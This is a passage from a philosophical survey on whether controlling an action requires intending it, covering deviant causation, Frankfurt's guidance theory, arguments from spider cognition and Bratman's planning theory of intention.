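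Davidson then identified an intention with an "all-out" judgement that an action of the intended kind is desirable, given what the person expects to happen. An ordinary desire corresponds to a more limited judgement. Someone who wants something sweet judges that eating a particular sweet would be good in so far as it is sweet, but the sweet may be poisonous. Davidson also argued that an intention differs from a belief that one will act, because the reasons for the two differ. A sailor intends to shorten sail because a squall is coming and the boat might capsize, but those facts alone are not evidence that she will shorten it. He later wrote that intending had come to seem the basic notion, on which acting intentionally and acting with an intention both depend.

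The later account made the claim that control requires intention more demanding. On the 1963 account, a creature acts with an intention if it goes behind a log because it wants food and believes there is food there. On the later account, it must also have judged in favour of going.

### The climber

By 1973 Davidson had also found a problem with the causal part of his theory. In "Freedom to Act" he described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that he loosens his hold. They cause the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he does not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this problem deviant causation. Davidson doubted that adding a further desire to loosen his hold would solve it, since that desire could also cause the movement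 by unnerving him.

He took another example from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man acted, because he fired the gun on purpose, but the death did not happen in the way he planned. In the climber's case, even the movement of the hand is not an action.

Davidson says that the climber may never have chosen to let go, so on the 1978 view one could reply that he had only a desire and a belief, not an intention. But the same problem arises if he does have an intention. Suppose he decides to let go now, and the decision so horrifies him that his hands go limp before he can open them. His intention causes what he intended, but he has no control over it. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* gives a version in which the intention is murderous. Davidson concluded that attitudes must cause an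 action "in the right way" for it to be intentional, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

### The first repairs

Christopher Peacocke (1979) and John Bishop (1989) required intentional behaviour to be sensitive to what the intention calls for. The climber's behaviour fails this requirement because his hands would have gone limp in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch holding the other man's rope to his hips. Someone letting go on purpose would have pulled their fingers free in the first case and undone the latch in the second.

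Peacocke himself described a problem case for this idea. A neurophysiologist reads my intentions from the state of my brain and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. My movements now match my intentions in every detail, but they depend on someone else's decision. Bishop held that I have lost direct control of my body, even if the neurophysiologist adopts a policy of always doing what I intend. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, reports wide agreement that I am not acting if the other person pre-empts my control, but continuing dispute about whether involving a second agent always has this effect. A reliable implant that replaces damaged nerve pathways seems to leave the person's control intact, and Buckareff thinks the same would be true of helpers who had pledged themselves to the person's goals.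 These distinctions are plausible, but they rest on a judgement about who is in control, so they can't be used to explain control in terms of sensitivity.

Markus Schlosser (2007) proposed a related repair, discussed by Di Nucci, which requires an intention to cause the movement in virtue of its content. The climber's nervousness breaks that connection because nervousness has no content. Torbjörn Tännsjö (2009) objected that when someone kicks a ball, many movements of the leg are not responses to the content of any wish. Schlosser's defenders can say that those movements are not intentional under such detailed descriptions. This reply defends the account of intentional action but makes the first reading harder to defend, since the kicker does seem to control the leg.

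Alfred Mele responded by requiring that forming the intention be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. But nerve signals and muscle contractions come between any intention and the movement of a hand, so one must either count them as part of the action or explain why they are harmless when trembling is not. This requirement also covers only how a movement starts, and a person can lose control halfway through. Mele and Paul Moser (1994) added that the agent must be guided by a plan contained in the intention. This handles the case of the gunman and the pigs, because the pigs were not part of his plan.

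Di Nucci objects that the plan would have to exclude endless further accidents, such as the bullet striking a protective vest and knocking the victim onto a knife. Even a plan fulfilled in every detail may not be enough. Ian fires at Jen, and an invisible superhero steers the bullet mid-flight exactly where Ian meant it to go. Di Nucci says that Ian did not kill her, since he did not control the shot. This case is evidence against the plan condition alone, but it less clearly refutes Mele and Moser's full analysis, which also requires the agent to have "suitably reliable control" over whether she succeeds. But that requirement presupposes control, so the analysis cannot serve as an account of control. Shepherd and others have since proposed other answers to deviance.

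Di Nucci concludes that control, rather than a psychological cause, makes something an action. The cases suggest that control is what the climber and the gunman are missing. They don't show that control is possible without intention, because the climber who decides to let go has an intention and lacks control. Showing that intention is unnecessary would take a case of control without a relevant intention. Frankfurt looked for one after rejecting causal history as the mark of action. The thermostat is at least suggestive, because it responds to an open window, while the climber's limp hands would not have responded to anything he learned about the rope.

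## 1978–1991: Guidance without intention

In *The problem of action* (1988), first published in 1978, Frankfurt rejects causal theories of action. He accepts that actions have causes, as other events do, but denies that having a particular kind of cause is any part of what makes something an action. An intention that sets off a movement may be over by the time the movement begins, in which case it doesn't explain how the person is connected to the movement while it lasts.

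Frankfurt's example is a man at a party who plans to spill his drink to signal his confederates to begin a robbery. The plan makes him so anxious that his hand shakes and the drink spills. As with the climber, the intention causes what was intended, but Frankfurt argued that the man isn't guiding the glass as it tips, regardless of what happened beforehand.

Frankfurt also complained, as Aguilar recounts in *The Standard Story of Action and the Problem of Agential Guidance* (2020), that causal theories make it mysterious how people know they are acting. If movements were actions because of their causal history, people would have to infer that they were acting from what had caused their movements, and acting doesn't seem like that to the person doing it. This complaint is weaker than the first, because people can recognise water without knowing what it is made of, and perhaps they can recognise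 their own actions without knowing what makes them actions.

### Frankfurt's definition

Frankfurt began with purposive behaviour in general. On his definition, behaviour is purposive when it meets two conditions:

1. Its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for forces which would otherwise interfere with it.
2. Whatever explains the situation that calls for an adjustment does not also explain the adjustment.

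The second condition should exclude a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, since the ball seems to have no separate mechanism for correcting its position. But a ball sitting in syrup, with a current pushing it sideways, seems to meet the condition. The current explains why the ball is off centre, the slope explains why it creeps back, and either could exist without the other. Frankfurt could answer that a slope is not an "independent causal mechanism", his phrase for whatever makes the adjustments, but he would then have to explain what a mechanism is.

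The widening of the pupils at dusk meets both conditions. It compensates for the fading light. The light fades because the sun sets, while the pupils widen because of a reflex, which a doctor can disable with eye drops without affecting the light. So the widening is purposive, but it is not something the person does. This is why Frankfurt added that the guidance must be the agent's. He held that in an action, the activity of the adjusting mechanism *is* the agent's guidance of the movement.

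(His vocabulary is a trap here. He called any movement that an agent guides an "intentional movement", but kept "intentional action" for what people do more or less deliberately. A creature can therefore make intentional movements, in his sense, without intending anything.)

Frankfurt's best-known case is a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. She is satisfied with its speed and direction and never touches the wheel or the brake. Frankfurt held that she is still guiding the car, because she is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and could do so more or less effectively. If she had fainted at the top of the hill, the car might have followed exactly the same path, but she would not have been guiding it, because she could not have steered or braked if a dog had run into the road.

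Di Nucci sees an advantage in the idea that the coasting driver has control without doing anything extra. If controlling a movement were another action, it would be circular to define action in terms of control.

### Standing by

Readiness to intervene isn't enough for guidance, though. The philosopher Lieke Asma (2021) describes a physiotherapist who loosely holds a patient's arm and moves it up and down. The patient could stop the arm at any moment, much as the coasting driver could intervene, but the physiotherapist is the one moving it.

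Frankfurt had described a similar case in 1969, in an argument about moral responsibility. Black wants Jones to kill Smith and will manipulate Jones's brain if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith, so Black never acts. Di Nucci notes in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that a guidance view still seems to make Black a participant, because he could have intervened. That is hard to believe if Black only watched.

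Breathing is the hardest case. *Agentially Controlled Action* describes how sensors in the brainstem and arteries track gases in the blood, and how a centre in the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of each breath in response. After a sprint, people feel out of breath and deliberately breathe deeply, which also involves parts of the brain associated with voluntary movement. People are thus ready to intervene whenever their oxygen supply is in danger. If such readiness is enough for action, as in the case of the coasting driver, every breath would be an action, perhaps even during sleep, since trouble with breathing can wake people.

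Di Nucci answered that we can't put off breathing or blinking indefinitely, so we don't have guidance over them. But people with a morbid fear of swallowing can avoid it for long periods, and nobody concludes from this that other people's unnoticed swallowing is an action.

In the cases of the arm and the breathing, something other than the agent is already steering. One could therefore say that readiness amounts to guidance only when nothing else is guiding. The coasting driver would still count as guiding her car, because gravity moves it without steering it. But a pilot watching an autopilot fly the plane would not count as guiding it, though he seems to be in control. *Agentially Controlled Action* proposes instead that the driver is doing more than she appears to, watching the road and continually judging that no correction is necessary. If she shut her eyes and went over an argument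 she'd had at work, she would lose control of the car, even if her foot stayed beside the brake.

These cases show that guidance takes more than standing by, but not that the missing element is an intention. Even if the patient intends his arm to go up and down, and is pleased that it does, the physiotherapist is still the one moving it.

### What the driver intends

Alfred Mele (1997) thought that Frankfurt's example of the coasting driver presupposed an intention, because she can be satisfied with her speed and direction only if she wants or intends something about the car's motion. Mele saw no obstacle to saying that she coasts because she wants to, or has decided to, and to reading that "because" causally, since she would have braked if she hadn't wanted to coast.

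Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that an intention to coast is possible, when he needs to show that it is necessary. The driver may simply intend to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting doesn't interfere with that. If something threatened to stop her getting home, that same intention would be enough to explain why she grabbed the wheel. She doesn't intend *not* to coast, but that doesn't mean she intends to coast. Jing Zhu (2004) had already argued that even if the driver must have some relevant intention, it need not cause what she does.

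This reply is convincing, but it weakens only the first reading, because the driver controls the coasting and need not intend it. The second reading is unaffected, because the coasting serves the journey home, and the driver intends to get home.

Di Nucci takes another argument from Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. Sartorio holds that a bystander who watches a child drown fails to jump in because he never forms an intention to jump in, and not because of any intention he has *not* to. Perhaps the driver, likewise, leaves the brake alone because she has formed no intention to use it. That may well be true, but it is equally true of a driver who has fainted, so the lack of that intention can't explain why one driver is guiding the car and the other isn't.

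Aguilar instead looks for the intentions that are supposed to guide movement. The most developed proposal is John Bishop's. On his view, an intention both starts a movement and sustains it to the end, as part of a feedback loop that the motor system sets up for that movement. Bishop can therefore agree with Frankfurt that the agent must be in touch with the movement while it lasts.

Something has to receive the feedback and decide what to change, but Aguilar cannot find a plausible candidate. It is hard to see how an intention, which is a single mental state, could process reports and send out corrections. A part of the feedback loop might do it, but then the same question arises about what goes on inside that part. Bishop appeals at one point to the agent's "central mental processes", but does not explain how they work. Aguilar suspects that this brings back an unexplained agent who does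 the controlling, which a causal theory was meant to avoid.

It is also hard to say what a guiding intention would be an intention to do. Suppose someone reaches for a cup on a moving train. If the intention is just to pick up the cup, it fits many different arm movements and does not determine which one is being guided. If it specifies an exact path for the hand, it rules out the corrections that the swaying of the train makes necessary. Aguilar presents this as a problem about identifying the guided action. It also counts against the first reading, for much the same reason as typing does. The person controls the corrections too, but an intention loose enough to permit them all does not include any one of them.

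Aguilar still sides with the causal theories. He argues that guidance needs some mechanism linking the agent to the movement, and that opponents of causal theories have offered neither a mechanism nor another way to explain what intentions explain. The demand for a mechanism is reasonable, and Frankfurt's own account of one is very vague. But a mechanism of guidance need not contain an intention, since the one that controls the pupils does not. This leaves the question of what else a mechanism needs for the guidance to belong to the agent.

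### Idle movements

If the driver's case does not refute the second reading, a counterexample would have to be something a person controls that serves nothing they intend. In *The Will* (1980), O'Shaughnessy thought he had found actions of roughly this kind, which he called "sub-intentional acts". His examples include idle tongue movements like the absorbed reader's. Such a movement is not intentional under any description, since the person has no reason for it and is unaware of it.

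O'Shaughnessy still traced these acts to the will. He thought that the person tries to move their tongue without being aware of trying. In a 2009 essay on sub-intentional actions, Helen Steward objected to reading mental states into agency in this way. She argued that when someone jiggles a foot or fiddles with a necklace, we have no evidence of a desire, a belief or an intention apart from the movement itself, and citing one adds nothing to the explanation. In her view, we look for such states mainly because we accept a theory that actions must have them. *Agentially Controlled Action* quotes a later book in which Steward says that the movement is the agent's own because the agent has a continuing power to prevent it, stop it, reverse it or change its speed. As it stands, that proposal has the same problem with breathing as Frankfurt's, but her point about evidence doesn't depend on it.

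John Searle's theory offers the best reply to Steward. In *Intentionality* (1983) he separated prior intentions, which people form in advance, from "intentions in action", which exist only during the action. Someone thinking hard about a problem may get up and pace the room without having decided to. Searle held that this person has no prior intention, but that the pacing still contains an intention in action. To show that an intention in action is distinct from the movement, he used a case from William James. A doctor holds down the arm of a patient who has no feeling in it, and asks him to close his eyes and raise it. When the patient opens his eyes, he is surprised to find that the arm has not moved. Searle concluded that the patient had an intention in action even though his arm never rose.

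On Searle's account, an intention in action has conditions under which it succeeds or fails. The patient's surprise is good evidence that he had such an intention and that it failed. There is no such evidence of an intention behind the movements of the reader's idle tongue. If a peppermint got in its way, the tongue would presumably move somewhere else, and nothing would have gone wrong. Insisting on an intention here adds nothing to the undisputed claim that the person moved their tongue.

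But the same feature makes the tongue a poor counterexample. If a movement has no course to keep to, there are no departures for adjustments to correct, so it fails Frankfurt's first condition. A better case is someone whose foot keeps time with a band, unnoticed, while they talk to a friend. The foot speeds up when the band does, and soon recovers after missing a beat. An intention in action is more plausible here, since the foot can be early or late. But the person hasn't settled on doing anything. At most they have an aim, meaning a state that represents something as to be brought about, and intentions are only one kind of aim. If intention means being settled on doing something, the tapping foot counts against the first and second readings, unless some subsystem is keeping time rather than the person.

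*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* adds examples from Kent Bach, who wrote in 1978 that people scratch itches and duck under flying objects too automatically for these to be "in any way intentional". Ducking plainly has a goal, so it avoids the weakness of the tongue example. A defender of the second reading could say that we all have a standing intention to protect ourselves, which ducking serves. Bratman doubted that such a general intention could explain why a particular response to a flying object is intentional. Nobody seems to form such an intention, either. Bach still thought that causal theorists had the right idea, but that they had explained how actions start and neglected how people carry them out.

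Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) is about movements that people do notice. A woman rumples a child's hair out of affection, someone jumps for joy, and a furious person scratches the eyes out of a photograph. Hursthouse held that such actions are intentional, but that the agent does not do them to achieve anything and would not have done them without the emotion. The person with the photograph doesn't believe that scratching it will hurt anybody. She was arguing against Davidson's claim that people who act intentionally always have a suitable belief and desire. Michael Smith later replied that this person does have both, because they want to scratch out the eyes and believe that moving a pin like *this* is a way to do it. That is true, but it doesn't explain why they want to scratch out the eyes.

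This dispute makes little difference to the three readings. The person intends to scratch out the eyes, and controls the pin under that description. Arational actions illustrate that someone can intend to do something without a further purpose, so if anything they support the first reading. They would be counterexamples only to the stronger claim that control requires a reason.

Guidance theorists wanted to account for cheering, pacing and habits such as brushing one's teeth without citing psychological causes. Asma argues that each of them has trouble explaining why a patient isn't acting when a physiotherapist moves his arm. Di Nucci added that agents must be in a position to know what they are doing, but the patient knows that his arm is going up and down. Bill Pollard added that habits are part of a person's nature and history, but the patient may have come for treatment every Tuesday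 for years. Guidance theorists could bring back psychological causes, but they would then give up what was distinctive about their theory. Asma instead returns to Anscombe's idea that agents know what they are doing without observing it. The patient has to feel or see what is happening to his arm, while someone buttoning a shirt knows directly that they are getting dressed. Someone pacing for no particular reason also knows directly that they are pacing.

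This handles the patient's case well, but not the case of someone who keeps time with a foot without noticing, since that person doesn't know about the movement in any way. Asma accepts a similar result for the order in which people put on their socks, which they usually don't choose intentionally. Anscombe's account of intentional action was not designed to settle the separate question of whether they control that order.

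### The argument from spiders

None of these human cases touches the third reading, since drivers and foot-tappers are all capable of intending. Frankfurt's argument against it concerns spiders. He compared a spider walking along the ground with one whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy has tied strings to them and is pulling. The first spider is moving its legs, and the second is not. The lecture notes *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* set out the reasoning in five steps, which run roughly as follows:

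1. In the lives of spiders, there is a contrast between acting and merely being moved.
2. The contrast in the lives of people is the same.
3. Spiders do not have intentions or deliberate about what to do.
4. So, from 1 and 3, intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So, from 2 and 4, intention cannot explain the contrast in people.

Frankfurt concluded that no account of action could rely on "concepts which are inapplicable to spiders and their ilk". That would exclude deliberation and self-consciousness as well as intention.

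*Mind and Reality Lecture 11* treats the second premise as the most promising to attack. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, gives a reason to doubt it: some actions happen without any awareness of reasons, while agents do others because they are aware of reasons for them. If only people act in the second way, there may be two similar contrasts rather than one. But the contrast between flying and falling is the same for birds and beetles, even though they fly with very different equipment. Intention could likewise be the human way of doing something that spiders do by other means. The second premise would then be true, but the fifth step would still not follow.

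But someone who wants to know whether control requires intention can stop at the fourth step. If a spider controls its legs and has no intentions, control does not require intention, whatever is true of people. An objection to the second premise supports the third reading only if it shows that spiders lack control, or have it only in some lesser sense.

The third premise therefore matters more, and it is less secure than Frankfurt supposed. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* draws on a 2011 review of spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. In the Philippines, the jumping spider *Portia labiata* hunts a spitting spider and takes a detour to approach it from behind. When the prey is a female carrying eggs in her mouth, *Portia* often takes the shorter route and approaches head on. She is less dangerous because she has to drop her eggs before she can spit. According to the lecture notes,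 this change of route is not evidence of planning, and an inherited response to each kind of prey would produce the same behaviour.

An experiment with a related species, *Portia fimbriata*, is harder to dismiss. The experimenters put each spider on top of a central pole, where it could see a lure, a dead spider mounted in a lifelike posture, on one of two ramps chosen at random. The lure was too far away to reach by leaping, so the spider had to climb down, losing sight of the lure, and then choose between two other poles, only one of which led to it. To reach the correct pole, the spider sometimes had to walk past the wrong one or set off directly away from the lure. The spiders had no experience of these routes, yet they chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

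The spider must have picked up something at the top that affected what it did at the bottom, but it need not have formed an intention. The simple rule about horizontal lines that Okasha describes might be enough to set its course, and a spider could remember a direction without being settled on going there. The lecture notes don't attribute intentions to spiders either. Denis Buehler, whose explanation of guidance came later, thinks that spiders very likely have no "conceptual intentions", and that many animals control their behaviour flexibly without them.

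The notes also raise a dilemma for Frankfurt. If spiders have intentions, his third premise is false. If they lack intentions and some other kind of representation guides their legs, it is less clear that the human contrast is the same. Only the first half of the dilemma supports the third reading, and only for animals with evidence of intentions. *Portia* is an unusually capable hunter, and Frankfurt could have made his case with a less capable animal. A caterpillar adjusts its grip on a swaying twig when it crawls along it, but not when a child drags it. A defender of the third reading must either attribute intentions to the caterpillar too or hold that it controls its crawling no more than a person controls the width of their pupils.

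## 1984–2000: Intentions as plans

Whether a caterpillar or a spider can intend anything depends on what an intention is. Anscombe and the early Davidson had studied intention mainly in actions already under way. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, began with intentions about future actions. Someone turning the ignition key would sound slightly odd saying that she intends to start her car, because she is already starting it, but she can naturally say what she intends to do tomorrow. Bratman took this to suggest that philosophers should first understand intentions about the future, and then ask what it is to intend something while doing it.

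In Michael Bratman's view, people are planning creatures. They settle things in advance and then rely on having settled them, and an intention is typically part of such a plan. *Disjunctivism about Intending* argues against treating intending as a plan-like state, but describes that view as overwhelmingly predominant. Treating intentions as plans also makes the claim that control requires intention more demanding, because planning to do something brings commitments that wanting to do it does not.

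### From Monday to Friday

Suppose the Friday traveller, who chose the 9:40 over an equally good 10:10, is visiting a sister. Because the traveller chose on Monday, they can tell her what time to expect them.

The plan is partial because it doesn't include how to get to the station, or from the far station to the sister's house. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman 2022) uses a similar trip, to see his sister in Boston, to explain why partial plans are sensible. People have limited time to think and limited knowledge of the future, so it is often better to leave details until later. But they have to fill in the details in time for the plan to work, so having a plan means having to work out how to carry it out. The traveller, for example, needs a ticket by Friday. Merely wanting something doesn't create this pressure, since someone can want to see Japan for twenty years without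 looking up a flight.

On Tuesday a colleague suggests a meeting at ten on Friday. The traveller would like to go, and can rationally want both the meeting and the trip, but can't rationally intend both while knowing that they clash. As long as the plan to travel stands, it filters out the meeting, so the traveller doesn't have to compare the merits of the two.

On Wednesday the traveller hears that the 10:10 has better seats. Most people would not reconsider their plan for that reason. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, emphasises that people often stick to a plan out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider. Deliberating would use up some of the time that the plan was supposed to save. He judges such habits by how well they generally work, so a habit can be reasonable even if it occasionally keeps someone to a plan they would have done better to drop.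 He also wants to avoid a kind of rule-worship, in which people follow a useful policy even when they can see that it will work badly in the case at hand, so the traveller should reconsider if the line closes.

In *Intention, Plans and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman calls intentions "conduct-controlling", while ordinary desires only have the potential to influence what people do. A traveller who intends to catch a train on Friday may badly want to stay in bed when the alarm rings. That desire is one influence among several, but the intention gets the traveller out of the house unless they reconsider it. Bratman said much less about how an intention then guides bodily movement, which later work on movement tried to explain.

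These roles come with norms that a person's plans should be consistent, include the necessary means, and be fairly stable. Philosophers also dispute why anyone ought to obey these norms.

### Desire, belief and the missing commitment

Many philosophers had hoped to explain intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs. Bratman called his 1984 argument against this approach "only indirect". He described a theory in which intentions are separate states of mind, and hoped its plausibility would count against reducing intentions to desires and beliefs.

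The traveller's desires and beliefs favoured the two trains equally, and the decision settled on one without adding a reason. A person can also have conflicting desires without being at fault, which isn't true of intentions. A reductionist might reply that the decision added the belief that the traveller will take the 9:40. Paul Grice held a view of this sort, on which intending to do something is willing it and believing that one will do it as a result. This would explain why intentions have to be consistent, since beliefs do too.

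But people sometimes intend to do things that they don't believe they will do. Bratman imagines planning to stop at a bookshop on the way home, while knowing that he goes into "automatic pilot" on his bicycle and may well forget. He still plans to stop, even though he believes neither that he will nor that he won't.

Weakening the required belief causes a different problem. Suppose that intending to do something requires only believing that one is more likely than not to do it. Someone with two errands might reasonably give each a 60% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of doing both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so this person could rationally intend each errand but could not intend to do both. Plans can't work like that, because they are useful only if intentions can be combined.

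A more sophisticated reduction drops the belief about success. On this account, the traveller intends to visit the sister if they want to see her, believe that an alarm will ring and that getting up will help, and would start to get up on hearing it without further reasoning. This explains Friday morning fairly well. It explains Monday to Thursday only if the same desire and beliefs also lead the traveller to buy a ticket and turn down the meeting. In that case, the desire and beliefs play the roles of a plan. The question about control is then whether someone can control a thing without being in any state that plays those roles towards it, and it matters little whether such a state is called an intention or a complicated kind of wanting.

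### Two targets

Bratman's best-known argument is about the Simple View, his name for the view that a person does something intentionally only if they intend to do it. John Searle accepted a very similar view, and most people would probably find the Simple View obvious. The first reading of the claim about control resembles it, with "controls" in place of "does intentionally".

The argument develops over three cases. In the first, someone plays a difficult video game in which they steer a "missile" towards a target. They doubt they will succeed, but they hit the target through skill and in the way they were trying to. They hit it intentionally. This case is compatible with the Simple View, on which they also intended to hit it.

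Next, an ambidextrous player plays two such games at once, one with each hand. They try equally hard at both, but hit target 1 and miss target 2. They still hit target 1 intentionally. If they intended to hit target 1, they must also have intended to hit target 2, since they had the same attitude to both. In this version, the two intentions are consistent because the player could have hit both targets.

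In the third case, the games are linked. Hitting either target earns a reward, but the machines shut down if the player is about to hit both. The player knows this and decides to try for each target anyway.

Bratman gives no odds, but a numerical example shows why this is sensible. Suppose the player has a 30% chance of hitting each target and the two chances are independent.

| What the two shots would do | Chance | Result |
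|---|---|---|
| Hit target 1 only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% | Reward |
| Hit target 2 only | 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% | Reward |
| Hit both | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | Machines shut down |
| Miss both | 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% | Nothing |

Trying for both targets gives a 42% chance of the reward, and trying for one gives 30%. Trying for both is better only because the game is hard. If the chance of hitting each target is p, trying for both wins with probability 2p(1 − p), which is greater than p only when p is below one half. A player with a 60% chance at each would win 48% of the time by trying for both, and would do better to try for only one.

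Now suppose that the player hits target 1. The argument runs as follows:

1. The player hits target 1 intentionally.
2. The player's attitudes to the two targets are alike, so they intend to hit target 1 only if they also intend to hit target 2.
3. Anyone who intends to hit each target while knowing that they can't hit both is irrational.
4. The player is not irrational.
5. So the player does not intend to hit each target and, by step 2, intends to hit neither.
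6. So the player does something intentionally without intending to do it.

Step 3 relies on what Bratman calls strong consistency, the requirement that all of a person's intentions fit into one plan that they could carry out if their beliefs were true. Hitting target 1 conflicts with hitting target 2 only because of what the player knows about the machines.

Each target separately guides the attempt that Bratman's player makes to hit it. If target 1 moves, the hand steering towards it moves too, and the player stops steering because they see that they have hit that particular target. This counts against the objection that what the player intentionally does is hit *one of the two targets*, which they can consistently intend. That description would fit someone aiming a single gun at two targets standing close together.

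These details are good reasons to think that the player *controls* the missile's flight into target 1. If the player does so without intending to hit target 1, the first reading is false. The second could still be true, because hitting target 1 serves something the player does intend, such as hitting one of the targets.

A defender of the first reading could say that the player controls only each missile's course. The player can consistently intend to steer one missile at target 1 and the other at target 2, and a hit is a result that may or may not follow. But the player steers each missile in order to hit its target, so it would be strange to say that their control doesn't extend to the hit. A 30% chance of a hit is no reason to deny this control. Even very good basketball players miss more than half of their three-point shots, and people don't put the successful ones down to luck.

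### Aiming without planning

If the player does not intend to hit target 1, Bratman suggests, they may instead intend to try for each target, to hit each one if they can, or to hit one of the two. He then distinguishes what a person intends from the "motivational potential" of the intention. An action is within an intention's motivational potential if the person could do it intentionally while carrying out that intention, given what they want and believe. Hitting target 1 is within the motivational potential of the player's intention, although the player doesn't intend it.

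This is a placeholder, as Bratman admits, and a full theory would have to list the conditions under which people do something intentionally without intending it. He sketches one set of sufficient conditions: the person wants to do the thing and for that reason intends to try, does it in the course of trying, does it in the way they were trying to, and succeeds in a way that depends appropriately on their skills. The word "appropriately" brings back the problem of deviant causation. It also suggests that the last two conditions are about control. If so, an account of intentional action needs an account of control and can't supply one.

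Another example doesn't depend on consistency. Someone runs a marathon knowing that it will wear down their sneakers, which are a family heirloom. If they think about this as they run, Bratman says, they may well wear the shoes down intentionally, but they don't intend to, because they never look for ways of doing it. Speaks (2004), in *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, finds such cases more convincing than the video games. They are less useful for the question about control, because the runner doesn't control the wear. If the shoes held up well, the runner would not start dragging their feet to wear them down. Even a runner who used the wear on the soles to judge the distance would only be monitoring it.

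Bratman's other example, a basketball player taking a jump shot, is more like the typist. The player knows that the shot involves stopping on the left foot, but a skilled player plans "at a level of abstraction appropriate to my skills" and needs to intend only the shot. If the floor is slippery, the player adjusts how the foot lands. The player therefore controls the stop, and even knows about it, without intending it as such. But the player does intend the shot, so this example is also consistent with the second reading.

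In the 1987 book, Bratman added that a guiding desire directs each of the video-game player's hands. The desire to hit target 1 keeps the hand steering, prompts small decisions about how to steer, and ends the attempt once the target is hit. This desire is an aim, but it lacks the commitments of a plan. It doesn't settle whether the player will hit target 1, and it doesn't stop them from trying for target 2. Nor would the player rely on it in making other plans, for instance by promising someone a photograph of target 1 exploding.

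Searle would have called what guides the player toward each hit an intention in action. His evidence for such intentions was the patient with the numb arm. Bratman replied that this case is a familiar argument for volitions, or acts of will, and that Searle then identified volitions with intentions without argument. The player could will each of the two hits, but if willing were the same as intending, doing so would be irrational.

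### Two bombers

The sneakers example belongs to a much older debate about consequences that people foresee but do not want. Bratman's 1987 book discusses a standard pair of cases from that debate. The Terror Bomber plans to kill children in enemy territory to break the enemy's will to fight. The Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will also kill the children in the school next door. He has thought hard about this and decided to go ahead. Both men expect the same deaths, and both believe that the raid will help to win the war.

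Bratman distinguishes the Terror Bomber from the Strategic Bomber by the role the children's deaths play in their plans. The Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, including what kind of bomb to use and when they will be at school, but the Strategic Bomber doesn't. If each is also considering a troop movement elsewhere that would have military advantages but lead the enemy to evacuate the children, the Terror Bomber's plan rules it out and the Strategic Bomber's doesn't. And if the children move to another school while the planes are in the air, only the Terror Bomber changes course.

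The Strategic Bomber is still responsible for the deaths. Bratman had argued in 1984 that our interest in holding people responsible affects which actions we call intentional, and he quoted Henry Sidgwick's remark that we can't escape responsibility for foreseen harm by saying we didn't desire it. But he thought this interest shouldn't affect what we say people intend, because intentions also have to explain what people go on to think and do.

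An obvious objection is that the Strategic Bomber intends the whole outcome, including the deaths, because he considered all of it and chose it over the alternative. Bratman answered that someone can take a consequence into account in deciding what to do without then being disposed to pursue it. That seems right about this bomber, who would be relieved if the school turned out to be empty, though it will not satisfy anyone who thinks the distinction lets him off too lightly.

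The Strategic Bomber has a kind of control over the deaths, because he could turn back, but none of his adjustments serve the goal of killing anyone. He controls the flight as an attack on a factory, just as the woman with the light switch controls her action as lighting the room. The deaths are therefore not a counterexample to the first reading. Target 1 is a better counterexample, because the player steers towards it.

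### McCann's objection

Hugh McCann defended the Simple View in "Settled Objectives and Rational Constraints" (1991). He argued that anyone who denies that the player intends to hit target 1 has to say that some other state, such as a guiding desire, plays the role of intention. The player has an objective, looks for ways of reaching it and steers accordingly. If a desire can do all this, then either we have two kinds of state where one would do, or the case for separating intentions from desires begins to look weak. McCann also thought that the same rational constraints would apply to this other state. If it is irrational to intend two results that one knows to be incompatible, it should also be irrational to pursue them both. Since it is plainly reasonable to try for both targets, it can be reasonable to intend to hit each of them.

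This amounts to relaxing the consistency requirement, and Bratman had left some room for that by saying only that intentions should be consistent "other things equal". A 42% chance of a reward instead of a 30% chance might seem to make other things unequal. Bratman replied that the player can get the better odds by trying for each hit without intending both, so the better odds don't justify inconsistent intentions.

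Speaks points out that this answer may not persuade people who hold the Simple View, because they probably think that trying to hit a target involves intending to hit it. He also compares the case to the paradox of the preface. An author who is 99% sure of each of 300 claims in a book should expect about three mistakes, and may say so in the preface while still believing every claim. These beliefs can't all be true, yet the author seems reasonable. If rational people can knowingly have inconsistent beliefs, perhaps they can knowingly have inconsistent intentions too.

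Bratman's strongest argument is based on how intentions rule out incompatible options. The traveller's intention to take the 9:40 rules out a meeting at ten. If the player's attitude to target 1 were like that, it would rule out trying for target 2, since the player knows that hitting target 2 requires missing target 1. But it does not rule this out. People who notice that their intentions conflict also tend to revise them, and the player feels no pressure to revise anything.

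McCann could accept that intentions usually have these effects and treat this case as an exception. "Intention" would then cover any objective that guides what someone does, whether or not they are settled on reaching it. The first reading would be much easier to defend, but mainly because it would be a weaker claim. If whatever a creature steers towards counts as intended, it is hardly surprising that creatures intend what they control. A cat chasing a bird would then intend to catch it.

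McCann returned to the dispute in *The Simple View again*, and Núñez (2020) reformulates the consistency requirement in *An alternative norm of intention consistency* so that cases where inconsistent intentions seem rational are not counterexamples to it. Some philosophers reject the Simple View but think that the video games don't refute it. Even if they are right, the jump shot would still count against the first reading, because that example doesn't depend on whether inconsistent intentions are irrational.

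### Building a planner

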